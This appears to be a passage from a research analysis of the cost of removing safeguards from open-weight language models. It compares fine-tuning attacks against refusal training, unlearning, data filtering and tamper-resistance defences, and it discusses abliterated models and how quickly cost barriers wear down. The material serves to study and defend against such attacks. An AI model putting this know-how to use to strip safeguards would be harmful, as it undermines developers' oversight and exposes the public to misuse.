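data saving = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

θ stands for the released weights, θʳ for the random ones and Dₙ for n examples of the harmful task. The attacker tries different training methods f from a set F, whose size reflects the attacker's budget. M scores how well the resulting model does the task, and each "max" picks the best result from any of these methods. If 100 examples take the released model to 80 per cent accuracy and a model with random weights to 60 per cent, the saving is 20 percentage points. Averaging over several values of n gives an overall figure.

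When data is plentiful, a random model may eventually learn the task just as well, so the advantage of the released model is speed. The second formula fixes the performance level p and compares the compute needed to reach it:

compute saving = C(F, θʳ, p) − C(F, θ, p)

C can be measured in FLOP, training steps, hours or the number of settings tried. A model that gives an attacker no advantage offers a saving of zero or less on both measures, but still saves time and data on legitimate tasks.

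Henderson and colleagues tested only the data measure, and on a very small scale. They used BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, and short professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify each person's profession. Identifying their gender was forbidden, and represented a government picking out members of a minority. Their defence, a forerunner of TAR, trained the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks of up to 16 steps.

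The simulated attacker then fine-tuned the defended model for up to 1,000 steps, using 50 trials to find the best settings. The researchers repeated the whole search six times. At every amount of data tested, the defended model was about as hard to adapt to the forbidden task as a random one, and it could still learn to identify professions. An older technique that tried to erase the gender information directly, without simulating an attack, made no visible difference.

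This was an early demonstration that a defender could train for resistance to later fine-tuning. It is weak evidence about modern systems because the defender had examples of exactly the task the attacker wanted, and the attacker used only ordinary fine-tuning. The defence included training on professions, which gave the defended model an advantage in that comparison, and nobody tested whether it could still learn other harmless tasks. Henderson and colleagues also recognised that an attacker could escape the defence by resetting part of the network, although this would lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

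The experiment's set-up shows a weakness in using data saving as the measure. In the original biographies, pronouns revealed a person's gender, and a randomly initialised model learned to identify it with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples. The researchers had to replace every pronoun with "they" or "their" before the pretrained model had an advantage worth removing. On the original texts, a perfect defence would have reduced the data saving to zero, but the attacker would still have needed only ten labelled biographies.

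### The removal ratio

Dividing the two costs gives a figure that is easier to compare between models than a difference:

removal ratio = removal cost ÷ retraining cost

A ratio of 1 means that removing the safeguard costs as much as retraining the model. If both costs count only compute and use the same baseline, the share of the retraining cost that the attacker saves is one minus the ratio. The attack on O'Brien and colleagues' model has a ratio of about 0.0005, so it saves the attacker more than 99.9 per cent of the retraining cost.

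The ratio of removal cost to retraining cost is meaningful only if both costs count the same things. Counting 50 trial runs ($1,250) in the removal cost but only one successful pretraining run ($46,000) in the retraining cost raises the ratio for that model to 2.7 per cent. But developers also need more than one attempt. O'Brien and colleagues made all the project's pretraining runs under a computing contract worth $476,000, and the trial runs come to less than 0.3 per cent of that. Either denominator can be correct, because someone retraining from a published recipe might need only one run, while someone without a recipe would need many.

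The same ratio can also mean very different amounts of money, depending on what the model cost to train. The table applies several ratios to the small research model and to a hypothetical frontier model that costs $300 million to train, which is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

| Removal ratio | Research model ($46,000) | Frontier model ($300 million) |
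| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.055% | $25 | $165,000 |
| 1% | $460 | $3 million |
| 10% | $4,600 | $30 million |
| 100% | $46,000 | $300 million |

Even if removing a safeguard from the small model cost as much as retraining the model, anyone who can afford a new car could afford to do it. Removal from the frontier model would cost millions even at 1 per cent of the retraining cost.

A ratio of removal cost to retraining cost measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and an attack on it still needs 300 million tokens. Each token takes about 14 times as much computing as in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so at the same efficiency and chip price the attack would cost about $360 instead of $25. Pretraining would cost about $18 million, and the ratio would fall to 0.002 per cent. The attack would cost more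 in dollars but less relative to retraining, so a claim about removal cost needs to include both the dollar amount and the ratio.

### What counts as retraining

Retraining cost is the price of an equally capable model, but most attackers only need a model good enough for what they want to do, and there may be cheaper ways to get one.

An attacker could train a specialist instead of a general-purpose model. Henderson and colleagues' baseline is already the cost of a specialist, because the randomly initialized model in their formulas has to learn only the harmful task. For identifying gender from pronouns, that cost was almost nothing. For a task that requires following scientific papers and explaining procedures, a specialist would also have to learn to read and write well, which takes up much of ordinary pretraining. It might still be much cheaper than a leading model. O'Brien and colleagues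 trained their unfiltered model only until it answered half the questions on a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, where guessing would get a quarter right. They did not try to match the best models of similar size. The training took about $46,000 of computing at current prices. The result is far from a usable weapons adviser, but it shows how much the cost depends on the ability an attacker needs.

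An attacker could also use distillation. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that distilling a whole model costs about as much as pretraining. Copying only one subject could take much less, as the 100 borrowed answers in *Fool's Gold* suggest, although the model that received them had already been pretrained.

Often the simplest alternative is to use a different open model. Henderson and colleagues make this point about restricting access to models, and it applies equally to safeguards in the weights: if an equally capable model is openly available, malicious users can turn to it. Should that model have safeguards of its own, the attacker has to pay to remove those as well, so its price is the cost of downloading it plus its own removal cost. What an attacker really has to spend is therefore

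attacker's cost = min(removal cost, retraining, a specialist, distillation, another adequate open model)

Full retraining is usually the most expensive item on this list, so its cost is a poor guide to how much protection a safeguard can give. If two open models are equally useful for some harmful purpose, and one costs $10 million to unlock and the other $25, the attacker will pay the $25. Raising the cost of unlocking the first model to $20 million would make no difference. The first model's safeguard would matter only if that model were clearly more capable than the second in a way the attacker needed.

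Russinovich therefore presents *Fool's Gold* as a defence for new models or new levels of capability. The ceiling is highest for a model that is ahead of every other open model, because the attacker has no ready substitute. But another company can lower the ceiling at any time by releasing a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

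## What removal costs on current models

On the open models that researchers have attacked, removing a safeguard usually costs a tiny fraction of what retraining would. The cost depends on how much of the dangerous ability the attacker has to restore or teach. A model that refuses requests already has the ability. A model that has gone through unlearning may have kept part of it, and a model that never saw the dangerous material has to learn the ability from scratch.

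### Why missing knowledge should cost more to restore

Refusal is a disposition, or a tendency to act in a certain way, and an attacker can change it with very few examples. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites a study in which training a model on ten harmful requests with answers was enough to make it produce harmful responses.

Unlearning often only blocks a model's access to knowledge instead of destroying it, which makes it easier to reverse than its aim would suggest. O'Brien and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning their protected models on ordinary text unrelated to biology. Models with circuit breaking soon started to answer questions about weapons-related biology again. The new text could not have taught them the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Models trained on filtered data did not improve,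 which suggests that they had nothing to recover.

This fits the pattern Casper and colleagues find across studies, where filtering durably protects whole technical domains but not dispositions. Filtering has not worked for niche scientific topics either. How the filtering is done also matters, since one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how models acquire each trait. Only a small share of documents contain precise technical facts, so a developer can remove most of those documents. Rudeness and compliance don't depend on any particular fact, and a model can learn them from almost any text. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked another team's models, which were trained on data filtered for harmful content in general, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered versions.

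### Refusal under continued training

Developers usually test their defences against a fine-tuning attack of fixed length. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if the attacker keeps fine-tuning beyond that length. It surveys fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and sorts them by the kind of training they use. One defence, KT-IPA, combines two kinds.

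| Template | What the training aims for | Defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust alignment | Refusals survive small changes to the weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Removal of harmful information | Activations on harmful text contain nothing an attacker can build on | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | After a simulated attack, the model is still safe or no longer useful | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
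| Coupling trap | Learning to give harmful answers damages general ability | SEAM, SDD |

Each template prepares the model for a limited attacker. In the robust-alignment group, for example, the developer looks for weights θ that keep

max over δ in Δ of L(θ + δ)

as low as possible. L is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well, δ is a change to the model, and Δ is the set of changes the developer has prepared for. Once the weights are public, nothing keeps the attacker inside Δ. A look-ahead defence has a similar limit, the length of the attack that the developer simulated.

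Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each one to four open models with seven or eight billion parameters and attacked every combination at three learning rates, which set how large an adjustment each training step makes. This gave 72 runs on defended models, and they did matching runs on undefended ones. In each run, the simulated attacker trained the model on 9,000 harmful requests with answers, going through the full set three times in 3,375 steps.

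At 21 points in each run, the researchers measured the model's harmfulness and capability. An automated judge scored its answers to 1,000 other harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how useful they were for the harmful purpose. The researchers tested capability with 600 general questions. They call the plot of both results against the amount of training a cost curve. An evaluator can use it to find the point where harmfulness passes a chosen threshold and check whether the model is still useful there. Comparing the curve with the undefended model's shows how much of the delay comes from the defence.

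In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. Most of the rise happened during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as the undefended model needed. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

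The results were less one-sided on some other models, as these runs at the highest learning rate show.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
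| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

With Vaccine on Llama-2, the attacker ended up with a more capable model than the developer released. With VAA on Qwen3, the attack wrecked the model, which then scored 0.255, close to what guessing would score on four-option questions. If a test had measured only harmfulness, that run would have looked like a partial success for the attacker.

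VAA on Zephyr was the only defence that clearly held, and it did so at all three learning rates. However, it lowered Zephyr's capability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. Zloczower and colleagues do not know whether it would withstand a longer attack. They ran each combination only once per learning rate, used a single set of harmful examples, and did not test any defence based purely on removing harmful information.

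The curves show that 3,375 steps were usually enough, but an attacker who planned a shorter run might have needed fewer, because the learning rate began near zero and rose gradually. If each request and its answer totaled 500 tokens, the full run's three passes would cover 13.5 million tokens and cost about a dollar at the rate worked out earlier for a model of similar size. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also found that attacks requiring no training greatly increased harmful responses from models built to resist fine-tuning, so step counts can overstate the cost of removal.

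There is much less evidence about limits on a model's goals. *Representational Inertia* showed that interfering with activations can bring back power-seeking in most models, but Zloczower and colleagues measured only harmful answers. Goals may be about as easy to change as refusals, since both are dispositions, but this is a guess until someone measures the same curves for goals.

### Slowing the attacker down

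Model immunization is another name for changing a model before release so that it resists harmful fine-tuning. In November 2026, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, presented a method called BECON that tries to slow the attacker's training. One can picture that training as a walk downhill, where height stands for the model's error on harmful answers. If the ground is much steeper in some directions than in others, the attacker may have to take small steps to avoid overshooting. Earlier work relied on this effect, and on a standard result for simple, bowl-shaped landscapes:

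(distance left after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × (starting distance)²

Here κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. When κ is large, the right-hand side shrinks slowly. But the formula gives only an upper bound on the remaining distance, so the attacker may reach the target much sooner. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also flatten the loss around the released weights, so that the attacker's first steps make little progress.

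One test compared BECON with TAR and RepNoise on Llama-2-7B, using only harmful examples in the attack. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automated moderator flagged as harmful.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 43% | 13% | 1% |
| 10 | 51% | 16% | 3% |
| 20 | 55% | 16% | 27% |
| 50 | 55% | 43% | 50% |
| 100 | 55% | 56% | 53% |

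BECON seemed to work almost perfectly after five passes of harmful fine-tuning, but by 50 passes half of the model's answers were harmful. At a higher learning rate, 55 per cent were harmful after only five passes. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. The protected model also did slightly worse on several general tests and learned school mathematics less well from harmless fine-tuning, although it learned to classify news articles better.

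### TAR's claims and later results

TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, was the most prominent early attempt to make such protection last. Working out exactly how each weight affects the result of a whole attack would be too expensive, so Tamirisa and colleagues use a shortcut. They treat the attack as a fixed shift d in the weights, and update the original weights θ by

θ ← θ − s · ∇H(θ + d)

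H measures harm after the attack, ∇H is the direction in which H rises fastest, and s sets the size of the adjustment. TAR finds the change that would make the attacked model safer and applies it to the model that the developer will release. The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, while most of the real tests used 500.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported the first safeguards that withstood a wide range of fine-tuning attacks. They tested whether attacked versions of Llama-3-8B could answer multiple-choice questions on three dangerous subjects, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

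| Subject | Undefended | RMU, an earlier unlearning method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 71% | 65% | 35% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 46% | 27% |
| Cybersecurity | 46% | 42% | 29% |

These figures are averages over up to 26 attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some learning rates and against methods that train only a small set of added weights. TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Its results on refusal were weaker. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 64 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary model, and conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

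TAR has done worse in later tests. Zloczower and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues in which changes as small as a new random seed overturned conclusions about TAR and RepNoise. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, TAR failed earlier than the other two defences. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* compared five methods under nine combinations of attack data and test, and TAR had the highest rate of harmful answers in every one. In one combination the rate was 91 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a model with only ordinary safety training. Some of this may reflect how hard TAR is to set up. O'Brien and colleagues call it delicate, and a team that reimplements it on a different model may not get its best performance, but a developer who adopted TAR would face the same difficulty.

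The paper that ran those nine comparisons also proposes PATCHER, a successor to TAR. TAR computes a new simulated attack for every update, so simulating long attacks takes too much compute. PATCHER computes one long attack, reuses the resulting shift d for many updates, and trains the model to give safe answers both with and without the shift. The paper's mathematical analysis supports longer simulations, because the possible error in the signal that guides the defender's training grows with the number of steps the real attack takes beyond the simulated one.

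PATCHER did much better than TAR, but its advantage over ordinary safety training depended on the attacker's data. In one test, the rate of harmful answers after an attack was 18 per cent with PATCHER and 56 per cent with ordinary safety training. When the attacker used a different set of harmful examples, the rates were 71 and 76 per cent.

Image models have the same problem. A developer might erase an artist's style from an image generator and then immunize the generator against relearning it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four immunization methods on image models, also in November 2026. For each one they calculated

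protection = 100 × (U(original) − U(immunized)) ÷ U(original)

where U is how well the model performs the unwanted task after an attack. Zero means that immunization made no difference, and a negative value means that it helped the attacker.

A method called IMMA scored only 18 to 24 across five artists even against the attack it was designed to resist, so the immunized model still imitated them about four-fifths as well as an unprotected one. When the attacker changed the training pictures and their captions, the score for one artist fell from 24 to −2. MIMA, which protects several styles at once, averaged 21 against the expected attack and −5 when the attacker used a higher learning rate. Some protection survived with a method called CLAMP, whose score for one artist fell from 37 to 32 under the combined changes to the data.

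Li and colleagues also immunized models with five different captions instead of one, but captions outside those five still weakened the protection for every artist. Preparing for more of the attacker's options may help a little, but the attacker can choose from far more variations than a developer can cover.

### Restoring unlearned knowledge

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, by Rosati and colleagues, has the broadest comparison of defences for dangerous knowledge. To get a baseline for their own method, SpecDef, they attacked ten earlier defences at up to five learning rates. An attack succeeded when the model scored more than 60 per cent on a test of weapons-related biology. The table shows the fewest training steps an attack needed to succeed at any learning rate, averaged over three runs.

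| Defence | Score before the attack | Fewest steps to recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 48% | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 23 |
| RR (circuit breaking) | 25% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 |
| SimNPO | 34% | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | 40 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | 43 |
| GradDiff | 23% | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 |
| Data filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | 41% | 126 |

Apart from data filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues applied to a different model, the other nine defences added between 10 and 56 steps to the attack. TAR did best, but its 66 steps were far fewer than the hundreds its developers reported. The learning rate explains much of the gap. At the lowest rate, seven of the nine still held when the attack stopped at 510 steps, and the TAR model had reached only 31 per cent. A developer who tested only at that rate could truthfully report that the safeguard had survived 500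 steps.

Refusal does not always take the fewest training steps to remove, although it is expected to be the easiest safeguard to remove. In a separate test by Rosati and colleagues, making ordinary Llama-3.1-8B give harmful answers took at least 40 steps, more than most of the unlearned models needed to recover their biology knowledge. The two tests use different data and scoring, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. They suggest that the extra effort of restoring knowledge comes more from finding accurate material and checking the result than from the number of steps.

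BECON has also shown some promise. Nguyen and colleagues used an unlearning method, NPO, to reduce a model's score on the biology test to 26 per cent. Relearning from 60 examples raised it to 63 per cent. When they combined NPO with BECON, the same attack raised the score to only 36 per cent. These attacks were short, though, and BECON's protection of refusals faded as training went on.

### Teaching what the model never learned

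The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* have the longest reported resistance to tampering. The filter flags any training document that contains at least two terms from a list, which an AI model extracted from papers on weapons-related biology. The stricter version of the pipeline discards every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The milder version also uses the classifier, but only during a shorter final stage. A complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which costs about $8,500 at the rental rate used earlier. The developer can use the filtered data for any number of models.

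The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text from those same papers. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo earlier techniques within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. However, attacks that interfered with the models' activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice tests. They failed when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, so they may have taught the models to exploit the format of the test.

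The figure of 10,000 steps is hard to reconcile with the 126 steps that Rosati and colleagues report for one of the same models. Rosati and colleagues' fastest attack used a somewhat higher learning rate than O'Brien and colleagues did. At a lower rate, the model had reached only 48 per cent after 510 steps. The tests may differ too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full biology test, and they removed questions that a model could guess without reading them. A rise from 41 to 62 per cent on an uncorrected test could therefore partly reflect test-taking skill. Even so, the 10,000-step result covers one set of attacks at one learning rate, and Rosati and colleagues describe a further attack, based on rescaling a model's weights, that defeats earlier defences.

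O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. Creating the collection of papers and its tests cost more than $200,000, and they suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good material. That would be hundreds of times the computing cost of the attack, and about as much as it cost to pretrain the model. The estimate is rough because nobody has measured how good the material has to be. The collection also covers a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and dangerous material might be harder to get.

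An attacker can put the information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when the summary was included. This may matter less than it seems, since someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model. But a capable model can also explain, combine and apply the information in a document, and these questions do not measure that help.

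Adding circuit breaking to data filtering covers part of this gap. Models with both safeguards often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer, and they better resisted interference with their activations. However, every combination failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

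### A released model with hacking material removed

These experiments used fairly small models, and few developers have tried anything comparable on a leading one. A recent exception is the Chinese company Moonshot. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor.

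There appears to be no public measurement of what it would cost to restore the lost ability, but the scores suggest that an attacker may not need to restore it. If putting the material back would only return the model to 90.5 per cent, the safeguard lowers its score by less than ten percentage points, and the model can already do most of the tasks on that test. Hacking is also harder to filter out than weapons-related biology because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and with defending computers. Casper and colleagues list abilities of this kind as an open problem for data filtering.

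The model's size also makes it harder to retrain. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 38 H100s, which together cost about $110 an hour to rent, and fine-tuning usually needs considerably more memory. An attacker would therefore need more money and skill to retrain Kimi than to retrain an eight-billion-parameter model. This barrier would exist even if Moonshot had filtered nothing, and it also affects hospitals and universities that want to adapt the model.

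## Who a cost barrier stops, and for how long

Retraining a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro to remove its safeguards is expensive, but only one person has to do it, because everyone else can download the result. The case for making safeguards more expensive to remove assumes that a higher cost means less harm. Shared copies weaken that assumption, and so does time, because removal that is expensive today may be cheap in three years.

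### One removal, many users

The music and film industries faced this problem with copy protection. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft explained why such protection tends to fail. They assumed that a few users will always get hold of a popular work in a form they can copy, that people copy what interests them, and that fast connections link those people. If so, protection can delay the first unprotected copy but has no effect on the copies that follow. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet*, a summary from the same year, concludes that copy protection has to be perfect, because a single uncontained copy is enough to defeat it.

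Biddle and colleagues also called a system weak if it was "break-once, break everywhere", meaning that what someone learns by defeating one player works on every other player of that kind. DVDs had this weakness, and people published the code for unlocking them on websites and even T-shirts. Open weights have it too, since every download of a model is identical. Makers of copy protection could at least design players that accept updates after sale, but a developer can't force an update onto weights that someone has already downloaded.

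Altered models are now easy to find. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a November article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) counts more than 6,500 on Hugging Face in July, under tags such as "abliterated" and "uncensored". An NPR story, WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, reports over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. But Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, had already put the number without safeguards at about 7,000 in November 2025, so the counts seem to depend on the search terms and don't give a reliable growth rate. They also count listings, many of which can come from one piece of work.

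Some users no longer need to download a model, know how to remove its safeguards, or have the hardware to run it, because they can buy access to an altered one. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells such access. Its newest model is a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. The company launched it at the end of August 2026, the same month Z.AI released the original weights, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026).

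The most obvious reply to the copy-protection argument is that hosts can take altered copies down. Legal pressure closed the central music servers of the 1990s and then Napster. Biddle and colleagues thought that if sharing retreated into small, isolated groups, even weak protection would be highly effective. Hugging Face is a central server of this kind, and in early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for cyberattacks. However, Stokel-Walker found other altered models by the same creator still there, along with similar ones from other people, and the company did not explain why it had left them up. File size helps the host a little, since a three-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take almost three days to download at 100 megabits a second. Small models lack this protection, and the recipe for making another copy still circulates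 after a takedown.

The most dangerous variants may also stay private. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to mass-market goods and excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. Many hobbyists want a model that never refuses, and some will publish one, but a group that has spent months teaching a model about weapons has good reason to keep it secret. The listings on Hugging Face mostly concern refusals, so they are a poor guide to how freely people would share restored knowledge of weapons, although one person willing to share it would be enough to make it public.

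Finally, nobody can share a removal that nobody could afford. This is true, but it helps only when the price is very high. Suppose 1,000 people could pay to unlock a model, and each has a 1-in-200 chance of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

If a higher cost halves the group, the chance that at least one person publishes is still 92 per cent. It drops to 5 per cent only when ten people are left. When attackers share their work, making removal somewhat more expensive has almost no effect until nearly everyone who would publish can't afford it. A moderate cost does stop some attackers if they keep their work private, because each of them has to pay for removal. A barrier of the same cost probably protects filtered weapons knowledge more than it protects refusals.

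### How fast a barrier wears down

Suppose removing a safeguard costs C today and the price falls by a factor of d every year. After T years it is C/dᵀ. An attacker with a budget of B cannot afford the removal while that figure stays above B, so the barrier lasts T years only if

C ≥ B × dᵀ

To stop an attacker with $10,000 for three years, a developer has to make the safeguards cost about $27,000 to remove today, if computing gets 1.4 times cheaper each year and nothing else changes. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed to a third each year, removal gets 4.2 times cheaper each year and has to cost about $740,000 today. A threefold gain is within the range of roughly two to six that Bengio and colleagues give for algorithmic efficiency.

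The estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is at the top of that range. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks. Within families of Llama models trained in the same way, they measured how much capability rises with training compute. They then worked out how much of the yearly progress among leading models extra compute could not explain. The result was a gain of 0.297 points a year on a scale where multiplying the compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points, so the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

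exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

| What gets cheaper | Yearly factor | Cost needed today to hold off $10,000 for three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | 1.4 | $27,000 |
| Computing, plus a threefold algorithmic gain | 4.2 | $740,000 |
| A sixfold algorithmic gain alone | 6 | $2.2 million |
| Computing, plus a sixfold algorithmic gain | 8.4 | $5.9 million |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It rests on three families of models, and the range Ho and colleagues report runs from no gain to fiftyfold. If the gain were fiftyfold, the cost needed today would be $1.25 billion. Chip rents don't fall smoothly either, and the price of an H200 recently jumped.

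The bigger problem with the lower rows of the table is that they apply a gain in training to the cost of tampering. Ho and colleagues measured how much compute it takes to train a model to a given capability. Progress of that kind lowers retraining cost, which is the ceiling on removal cost, but it does little to a safeguard in weights that are already public. (It may do something, since a more efficient training method can speed up fine-tuning too.) What lowers removal cost directly is cheaper hardware and better attacks. An attacker who can either tamper or retrain will pay, after T years,

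min( R ÷ (h × a)ᵀ , K ÷ (h × g)ᵀ )

where R is today's removal cost, K is today's retraining cost, and h, a and g are the yearly gains from hardware, attacks and training methods. For example, take a frontier model that cost $300 million to train and has a safeguard that costs $3 million to remove. Let h be 1.4 and g be 6, and assume that attacks don't improve.

| Years after release | Removal cost | Retraining cost | Cheaper option |
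| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $3 million | $300 million | Removal |
| 1 | $2.1 million | $36 million | Removal |
| 2 | $1.5 million | $4.3 million | Removal |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $0.5 million | Retraining |

For the first two and a half years, the barrier falls slowly, at the pace of hardware improvement. After that, retraining is cheaper than removing the safeguard, and the barrier falls at the faster rate. Applying the combined rate of 8.4 to the removal cost from the start would put the attacker's cost in year three at about $5,000, which is a hundred times too low. The removal ratio is just as misleading here, because it rises from 1 per cent to 36 per cent by the second year even though removing the safeguard has become cheaper.

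The assumption that attacks don't improve is the weakest part of this example. Attacks get better in jumps, and nobody has a yearly rate for them. When O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025, their attacks used more steps and more data than any earlier study in their comparison, and their filtered models largely held for 10,000 steps. In 2026 a different attack on one of those models succeeded in 126 steps. The tests differed, but at face value the number of steps needed fell 80-fold in about a year. Rosati and colleagues argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the original result was an artefact of the particular weights the developers happened to use to represent the model, which would mean that much of the barrier never existed. Two sets of weights can give identical answers and still respond very differently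 to training, and the paper reports reproducing the filtered model's apparent resistance in an unfiltered one with little compute.

### Whether bigger models are harder to unlock

Most of the evidence comes from small models, while the dangerous ones may be a hundred times larger. A simple way to describe the effect of size is a power law:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ

Suppose the removal cost for a larger model is C₀(N/N₀)^k, where C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, N is the larger model's parameter count, and k sets how fast the cost grows. If removal costs $200 for a model with seven billion parameters, which is near the top of the estimates for the longest attack on *Deep Ignorance*, then for 700 billion parameters it costs $2,000 if k is 0.5, $20,000 if k is 1, and $2 million if k is 2. For the larger model to hold off an attacker with $10,000 for three years, k would have to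 be about 1.07 if only hardware improves, or 1.78 if costs fall at the combined rate, a factor of 4.2 a year.

Estimates of k were guesswork until November 2026, when Glarou and Jaggi published measurements in *DETER* from which it can be calculated. They used models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters, and medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They call this step suppression. To test it, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on all the text.

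The compute needed per token is proportional to the model's size, so k is 1 if larger models need the same number of tokens as smaller ones, and above 1 if they need more.

| Safeguard | Tokens to undo it, 113 million parameters | Tokens to undo it, 1.03 billion parameters | Implied k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 | 0.9 |
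| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 | 1.2 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 1.8 |

A k of 1.8 is the most encouraging result in this literature. At the largest model size, suppression made the attacker use 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone did, with little loss of general ability, although the model also got somewhat worse at biology. Glarou and Jaggi caution that they tested only one subject, pretrained each model once, and did not try every kind of tampering. They also changed the settings for suppression and token filtering at the largest size, so part of the trend for those two methods may come from the settings.

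The starting cost is also very low. Undoing suppression in the largest model took about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or roughly three cents at the rates used for *Deep Ignorance*. Extrapolating to 700 billion parameters with a k of 1.8 goes far beyond what the data can support, and still gives only about $2,500. Plain document filtering starts higher, at $200, but has a k of 0.9. Extrapolated to the same size, its cost is about $12,000, which would keep out an attacker with $10,000 for some months.

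Size also affects the removal ratio. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so pretraining compute grew with the square of model size, and k would have to be 2 to keep the ratio level. Even with suppression, the tokens needed to undo the safeguard fell from 0.017 to 0.010 per cent of pretraining tokens as the models grew. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) had reported the same trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, where attackers needed a smaller share of pretraining compute to undo the filtering in larger models. This happened even though the largest filtered model was so bad at medicine that an unfiltered one could match it with 7,000 times less pretraining compute, so a model's ignorance at release is a poor guide to how long it will last.

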